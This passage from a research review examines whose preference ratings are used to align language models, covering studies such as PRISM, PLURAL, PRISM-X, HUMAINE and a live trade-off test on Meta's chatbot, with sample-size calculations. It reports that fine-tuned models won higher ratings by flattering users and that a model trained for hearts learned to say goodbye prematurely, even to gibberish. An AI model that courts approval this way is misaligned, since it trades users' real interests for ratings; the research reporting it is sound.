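The researchers next fine-tuned seven language models separately on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the output. On a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.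 So it matters whose ratings a developer uses, although the effects are small. The method of combining conflicting ratings had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while keeping only the majority's view reduced it by 0.158.

The models trained on Black or conservative participants' ratings were not necessarily worse for those people. Both groups had found more of the original responses emotionally aware, so their ratings may have trained the models to treat such responses as good enough. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' output by its own standard, which the researchers checked against expert judgments (85% agreement) but not against each group's. Testing whether a model trained on conservatives' ratings serves conservatives better would require showing them its output.

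### Small groups, noisy scores and individual differences

The people in these datasets also differ from the groups they are used to represent. PRISM's participants speak English, use the internet and do paid online tasks. Of those from the Middle East, 94% are from Israel. A Mexican in PRISM may have more in common with the other participants than with most Mexicans, which would make national differences look smaller than they are. Community Alignment's annotators work in their own languages, but they are also paid online workers, and Zhang and colleagues could balance only 2,215 of them by age, gender and ethnicity.

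An average across a large group can hide worse results for a smaller group within it. Kirk and colleagues simulated a small panel choosing one of the 21 models for everyone in the American sample. Compared with a representative panel, a panel of 100 White participants tended to choose models with a higher average rating across the whole sample, but non-White participants were worse off. Similarly, a country's reward model could become more accurate nationally while becoming less accurate for a minority. Wu and Bodhwani recommend data with individual records so that researchers can check whether success at the national level holds for groups within the country.

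Dividing participants into smaller groups leaves fewer choices per group, however. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants born in Africa than it did overall, but the order of the models also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to turn recorded choices into written principles. It tried to explain the preferences of two regions in PRISM, using 30 pairs of responses for one and 80 for the other. The results suggested that the first region liked concise responses and the second often wanted more detail, but 30 pairs could come from a handful of people.

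Individuals are not fully consistent either. In the few cases where a PRISM participant rated the same response to the same message twice, the two scores differed by 5.8 points on average, though the median difference was only 1. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as a tie. SCPO's training examples include a choice based on a Chilean participant's scores of 94 and 93, which could easily have been reversed.

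In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and had them rate and rank four conversations. The highest-rated conversation was also ranked first in 68.8% of cases, so even a perfect model of someone's ratings would often get their favourite wrong. Participants' general wishes were more stable. When shown the instructions for an AI they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

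Because people within a group vary so much, a person's own history may predict their choices better than their demographics do. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) supports this for a related task, predicting how individuals rate pieces of text. Models that could identify each rater and learn from their earlier ratings did better than models that had only demographic traits. More detailed demographic profiles did not eliminate the difference, although the paper cites one earlier study with the opposite result.

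Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal weights to people's choices between chatbot responses in PRISM and Community Alignment, but these weights gave no reliable benefit over shared ones. This held even for the 37 people in their Community Alignment sample who had each made at least 250 comparisons, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the result.

The type of judgment may explain part of the difference. Someone who finds most texts offensive will consistently give high ratings for offensiveness, and a model can learn this from a few examples. When the same person compares two responses, their strictness affects both equally and cancels out. That leaves only differences in what people value, which are harder to learn, especially from responses that express similar values.

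Shared preferences were much easier to detect, but even they depended on the dataset. Fitting a single set of preferences to everyone in PRISM raised the accuracy of predicting their choices from 59% to 63%. When Eldagla and colleagues applied these preferences to English-language choices from Community Alignment, accuracy was lower than with the original reward model. The two sets of choices differed in their people, topics and candidate responses, so the result can't be attributed to culture alone.

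Researchers who want to find personal differences sometimes select the choices most likely to show them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reduced PRISM to 723 people and 16,705 pairs, keeping messages that seemed to invite a personal answer and pairs on which five model judges disagreed. This selection makes sense for developing a method, but a gain on such pairs will overstate how often personalisation matters in ordinary use, because the selection leaves out cases where nearly everyone wants the same response.

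### The test that is still missing

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that evaluates an interpolated model, or one conditioned on trade-off weights for named objectives, on either dataset and reports the results by group. SCPO reports results by country, but it trains a separate reward model for each country and has no adjustable setting. LoRe and the related method of Eldagla and colleagues fit weights to people's choices, but the weights apply to unnamed basis scores, and the researchers report accuracy over individuals instead of groups. *MixDPO* (2026) breaks down results on PRISM by age, gender, education and employment, but it models the strength of people's preferences instead of a trade-off between qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

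Researchers could run the missing test on existing data. They could score the recorded responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, fit one pair of trade-off weights to the choices of some Indian annotators, and use the matching setting to predict the choices of other Indian annotators. They would then compare that setting's accuracy with the accuracy of one fitted to the choices of annotators from all five countries and one fitted to those of Brazilian annotators.

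Detecting a small difference between settings would take many choices. If the Indian setting and the pooled setting rank 10% of pairs differently, and the Indian setting is right in 60% of those cases, its accuracy is two percentage points higher. With 281 pairs, as SCPO had for South Africa, the settings would disagree on about 28, and the Indian setting would be right on about 17 of them. Two equally good settings would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. With 1,000 pairs, they would disagree on about 100, and the Indian setting would be right on about 60. Equally good settings would produce a split at least that uneven only about 6% of the time, or somewhat more often because choices by the same person are related.

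PRISM is too small for this in most countries. Agarwal and colleagues considered it too small even to train country-specific models and used Community Alignment as a baseline instead. After keeping only prompts that annotators wrote themselves, they still had 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil.

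## Judgments of model outputs by members of the group

The most direct way to find out whether an adjusted model suits Brazilians is to ask Brazilians to judge its responses. Searches up to December 2026 found no study in which members of a named group judged an interpolated model or one conditioned on trade-off weights. In closely related work, people in India, Brazil and Japan have judged models fine-tuned for their countries, returning PRISM participants have judged models fine-tuned on their own ratings, and Meta has changed a trade-off weight in a chatbot that the public was using.

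### A separate model for each country

Agarwal and colleagues published PLURAL in July 2026. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. Survey answers are too terse to train a chatbot on, so the researchers had language models turn them into conversations. For each respondent, a model received demographic details and answers to a group of related questions, then wrote a realistic request for advice, a response that fitted the answers and a response that contradicted them. In one example, a Brazilian woman in her fifties asks whether to join an unofficial strike over safety at her factory. The preferred response, which fits her answers, advises against it, and the other encourages her to consider it. Repeating this for 100 people in each of 20 countries produced about 500,000 pairs of responses.

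The researchers fine-tuned a copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for each of five countries. They tested the copies against GLOBE, an independent study of more than 17,300 middle managers that scores 62 societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and acceptance of hierarchy. Each copy answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, scored every answer from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. The error is the gap between the copy's average score and the country's score, averaged over the nine dimensions.

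Fine-tuning cut the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India, from 1.30 points to 0.94). Naming the country in the prompt cut it by only 1.4 to 6.3%, which could be due to chance.

Much of this improvement may have little to do with the particular country. The countries' own profiles are 0.494 points apart on average, but the fine-tuned copies are only 0.089 apart, or about 18% of the real spread. By the triangle inequality, a copy that lies 0.089 from India's copy is at most 0.94 + 0.09 = 1.03 from India's profile, which is still 21% better than the original model. Some pairs of copies must be further apart than the average, but a copy made for another country could probably have achieved most of India's 27.7% improvement. The training method is partly responsible for the small spread among the copies. Copies trained to imitate the preferred responses, instead of learning from pairs,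 kept up to 30% of the real spread.

In the human test, each evaluator saw ten dilemmas. Each dilemma came with two responses in random order, one from the PLURAL model for the evaluator's country and one from a comparison model. The comparison model was the original Llama model for 104 evaluators and a model fine-tuned on their country's choices in Community Alignment for the other 72. The table shows the estimated probability that an evaluator picked the PLURAL model's response.

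| Rival | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

Both Indian results, the Japanese result and the overall 66% are statistically distinguishable from 50%, but the two Brazilian results and the overall 57% are not. Brazil was a harder case than India in both comparisons because its cultural profile is further from the global average, so a general drift towards that average would help less there. Showing Indian evaluators the Japanese model's responses would reveal how much of the preference depends on the country.

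For each comparison, the researchers showed evaluators the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. This is sensible in a small study, since comparing near-identical responses is uninformative, and it doesn't in itself favour either model, because a high score on assertiveness is no better than a low one. But the win rates describe only 4% of a set of dilemmas that was already designed to bring out cultural values. If the models were equally good on the other 96%, the win rate over the whole set would be 0.04 × 66% + 0.96 × 50% = 50.6%. The true figure is probably higher, because the models will also differ on some of the other dilemmas. Measuring how often an Indian user would notice the change would require a random sample of requests.

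### Typical, preferred or beneficial

Agarwal and colleagues asked about typicality because a few dozen online workers can report what is common in their country, even though their personal values can't represent the nation's. The evaluators were unrepresentative, since 52 of the 68 in India were under 30 and 53 were men.

Judgments of typicality and of personal values can produce very different win rates. Suppose 60% of a country's people would put family before career, and everyone there knows it. A response that puts family first would win every judgment of typicality but only 60% of judgments about the evaluators' own values. If people overestimate how traditional their neighbours are, a response could even win on typicality when most people reject it. One Japanese evaluator, explaining their choices, wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about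 individual expression.

The evaluators also said which response fitted their own values, but the published analysis covers only typicality. Even their answers about values would not show which response they would rather receive. For example, a woman with traditional views who is considering a job abroad might want to hear the case for going.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked participants directly about their preferences. Each of the 530 returning participants talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was an unadjusted Llama model, and the second was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM choices. The third added a personal setting, a list of numbers learned from that participant's ratings two years earlier. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt. The personal setting mixes shared components in different proportions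 for each person, so the third model resembles a conditioned model, but the components don't stand for named objectives.

After one response from each model, participants chose the personal model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the unadjusted model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the unadjusted one on a 100-point scale, and the personal model another 1.5 points higher. About three-quarters of the personal model's gain over the unadjusted model therefore came from training on what people in general had liked. Without the pooled model for comparison, the whole gain would have appeared to come from personalisation.

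This is a reason to be cautious about other user studies. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, a 2026 paper on personalised assistants, participants found the personalised reply more appropriate than an unpersonalised one in 62% of comparisons. They also tended to like replies that asked before taking action, which many people might want whatever their profile.

Describing people to the model worked badly in PRISM-X. Versions given only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment averaged 52 points, compared with 65 for the personal setting. This was partly because the prompted models wrote shorter responses, and each additional 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. The models were also small, and a stronger one might use a description better. Participants rated the acceptability of methods that learn from explicit feedback at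 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history at 52. A developer who picks someone's setting from their nationality may therefore annoy them even if the setting is a good guess.

People can also prefer a model that isn't better for them. The fine-tuned models agreed with users more, flattered them more, and behaved more like friends. With length and other traits held constant, one extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a participant rating 2.2 points higher. A group could likewise prefer a setting because it is more sycophantic and be worse off after a year of using it.

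Measuring benefit requires following people over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some talked to a model with access to their answers to a long questionnaire, some to one with memory of earlier sessions, and some to one with no information about them. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation but didn't find the personalised models more useful or competent than the unpersonalised one. Personalisation also didn't change their confidence in their ability to cope.

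The researchers had planned for 380 people per condition, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so the study could have missed smaller gains. Five days of ratings also can't show whether anybody's relationships improved. But the researchers did find an effect outside the chat that a choice between two responses would never reveal. People who used the plain model or the one with a memory became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those whose model had the questionnaire did not.

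After the first session, people assigned to the model with a memory were less inclined to take its advice than people using the plain model, even though the memory was still empty. The researchers suspect that the instructions to personalise caused the difference. A fair control would keep those instructions but give the model another person's details instead of the user's.

### Which groups disagree, and about what

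A developer with money to test only a few groups needs to know where preferences differ most. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) provides some evidence from HUMAINE, a large study published in March 2026 by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. The study shows how far identified groups disagree when they judge the same 28 models. Because those models are unadjusted, it can't show that any adjustment works.

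Prolific recruited the 23,404 participants, who lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. Each participant chose a subject and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked an overall winner or declared a tie. They also compared the models on four narrower qualities.

Because everyone has an age, an ethnicity and a political leaning, the analysis has to separate the three. It models the advantage of model A over model B for a given person as

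η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (1/√3) × Σ (u_A − u_B), summed over the person's age, ethnic and political groups.

Here θ is a model's general appeal and u is the adjustment for a group. The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are proportional to exp(η), ν and exp(−η), so a larger ν means more ties. If young people like a model and also lean Democratic, fitting the traits together helps show whether the preference is linked to age or party. The analysis also pulls each group's adjustments towards zero unless the data support a difference. This matters because each group made only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or about five to seven for each of the 378 possible pairs of models if spread evenly.

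Age divided people most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models are nearly tied, so a shift of a place or two could be noise. The difference between age and the other two traits is more convincing, because all three comparisons use the same closely spaced ranking.

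Cultural adjustment is usually based on country labels, which would miss this kind of difference between age groups. But HUMAINE covers two similar countries, so it can't show whether age matters more than nationality. It also didn't stratify by education or religion. Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have judged the models on different tasks.

The small political differences probably reflect those subjects too. Over 70% of the conversations were requests for information, most often about health and then sport. Politics matters more when the subject is contested. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected 208,152 evaluations from 7,434 people of AI responses to 200 prompts from Reddit users. For every model except Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, liberals on average approved of the default responses more than conservatives did. The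 gap varied by issue, and on a few issues conservatives approved of most models' responses more than liberals did. A political setting might therefore help with some questions and be pointless for the rest. Asking people whether they approve of each response, instead of which one they prefer, can also uncover a response that both sides accept, in which case neither needs a setting.

HUMAINE also shows that some qualities are hard to judge in ordinary conversation. Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons overall but in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety. A question about a football result, for example, will rarely lead either model to do anything unsafe. To test a harmlessness setting, researchers would need requests where more caution changes the response.

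Pooling the votes can hide groups that the winner serves badly. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses HUMAINE by ethnic group. It also reanalyses LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two models, by the language of the prompt. For the five most disputed pairs of models on LMArena, two language groups drawn at random disagreed about the better model 42 to 47% of the time. These are the most extreme of many pairs, so chance has probably inflated the figures. Language affects how competently a model writes as well as whose tastes it suits.

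Their remedy is to select a mixture of models, p, and assign users to them at random. In its most cautious form, the method chooses p to maximise

the minimum, over groups g and rival models q, of Pr(members of g prefer p to q).

With pooled LMArena votes, the usual version of this method selects only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the cautious version spreads users over four models. On held-out votes, the cautious version raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. A developer could use the same calculation to decide which few settings of an adjustable model to offer. But if the developer knows which group each user belongs to, giving each group its favourite setting would serve it better than drawing a setting at random.

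### Changing a trade-off weight in live use

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested trade-off weights on the public. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a response, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which is 0%, 9% or 23% of the total weight. They then ran an A/B test that randomly assigned each user one version, with at least a million prompts per version.

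| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness figures are reward-model scores, but the hearts are users' reactions to answers to their own requests. Changing the weight therefore changed what users did, which a Pareto front alone can't show. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores also correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts, the behaviour it was trained on.

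The last column shows how a model can get approval without being more useful. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one, and the model learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the most heavily trained one sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who had typed gibberish. Some of the extra hearts may have been for cheerful endings to conversations that should have continued.

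The 9.7% gain is also much less certain than the 28% gain. In a million prompts, it means about 1,097 hearts instead of 1,000, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from under 1% to nearly 19%. That interval assumes every prompt is independent, but the same person may send many, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Han and colleagues found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but they didn't break the results down by group of users. Hearts could rise overall even if one group found the bubbly tone irritating, and users who never leave hearts don't affect the result. The test could be repeated only within large groups, because an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in something that happens once per thousand prompts requires about 1.6 million prompts from the group for each version.

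### What a direct test would take

People have judged the output of models with adjustable trade-offs in a few small studies, but never on behalf of a group they belonged to. The crowdworkers who rated Personalized Soups followed assigned preferences, and the 12 volunteers in the study by Cheng and colleagues all judged the same five pairs. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), participants adjusted the balance between realism and vivid colour in AI-generated magazine covers themselves. Because the researchers had set the editorial goal, the study tests whether people can reach a given trade-off rather than which trade-off they want.

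Recent work on language models still relies on automated scores. *One Model for All* (2026) evaluates a model conditioned on weights for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour by its hypervolume and by how well its scores follow the requested weights. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) also uses learned evaluators and recommends safety and privacy evaluations before anyone applies such models to real users. It points out that a user who can lower the weight on harmlessness may get more harmful responses.

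PRISM-X supports using simulated users only for a first screening of settings. GPT-4o played each participant and reproduced the overall ranking of the four models almost perfectly. But even when it read the participant's real conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Suppose researchers fit one setting to some Indians' choices and another to some Brazilians', then ask other Indians which setting's responses they prefer. If the true share who prefer the Indian setting is p, the number of independent judgments needed is

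n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 780 judgments, 60% takes about 195, and 66%, like PLURAL's overall result against the original model, takes about 75. Small panels can therefore detect large preferences, but detecting the benefit of an adjustment that helps only occasionally takes hundreds of judgments from every group.

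If the analysis leaves out ties, getting 780 decisive judgments requires about 870 comparisons at HUMAINE's 10% tie rate for overall preference, and over 2,200 at its 65% tie rate for trust and safety.

The required number of judgments rises further when the same people judge repeatedly, because someone who likes long answers will choose them every time. If each person makes m judgments and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the 780 judgments become about 1,490, from roughly 150 people. In PLURAL's Brazilian evaluation, 40 people made about 400 judgments, with an estimated win rate of 58%. If those judgments had been independent, the win rate would have been more than three standard errors from 50%. The result wasn't significant once the analysis allowed for repeated evaluators and repeated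 dilemmas, so the 400 judgments carried about as much information as 150 independent ones, or less.

Researchers may need a larger sample to show that Indians and Brazilians need different settings rather than share a favourite. If 55% of Indians and 50% of Brazilians prefer the Indian setting, detecting the difference takes about 1,560 independent judgments from each group. If most Brazilians prefer the other setting, and only 45% choose the Indian one, about 390 from each group are enough.
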